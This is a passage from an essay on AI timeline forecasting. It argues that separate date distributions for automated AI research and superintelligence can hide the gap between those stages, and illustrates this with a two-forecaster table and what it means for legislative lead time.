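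The best reply to the case for dates is to forecast them for several stages. The AI Futures Project does this by publishing a probability distribution over dates for each stage, and Ord praises the approach, though he finds the group's forecasts a bit too early. A laboratory can then plan around the range of likely dates for the stage that requires new safeguards, and a legislature can do the same for the stage its law addresses.

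Even this mixed form can hide a sudden jump, because separate distributions do not show how long the gaps between stages will be. Suppose two forecasters each give automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2032. Both also split superintelligence evenly between 2032 and 2036:

| | If automated research arrives in 2028 | If automated research arrives in 2032 |
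|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | Superintelligence in 2032 | Superintelligence in 2036 |
| Second forecaster | Superintelligence in 2036 | Superintelligence in 2032 |

Their published dates would be identical. But the first forecaster expects four years between the stages whatever happens, while the second gives a 50% chance each to a gap of eight years and a gap of less than one year. A legislature that needs a year to bring a law into force could wait for the first stage if it trusted the first forecaster, but would have to act before that stage if it trusted the second.
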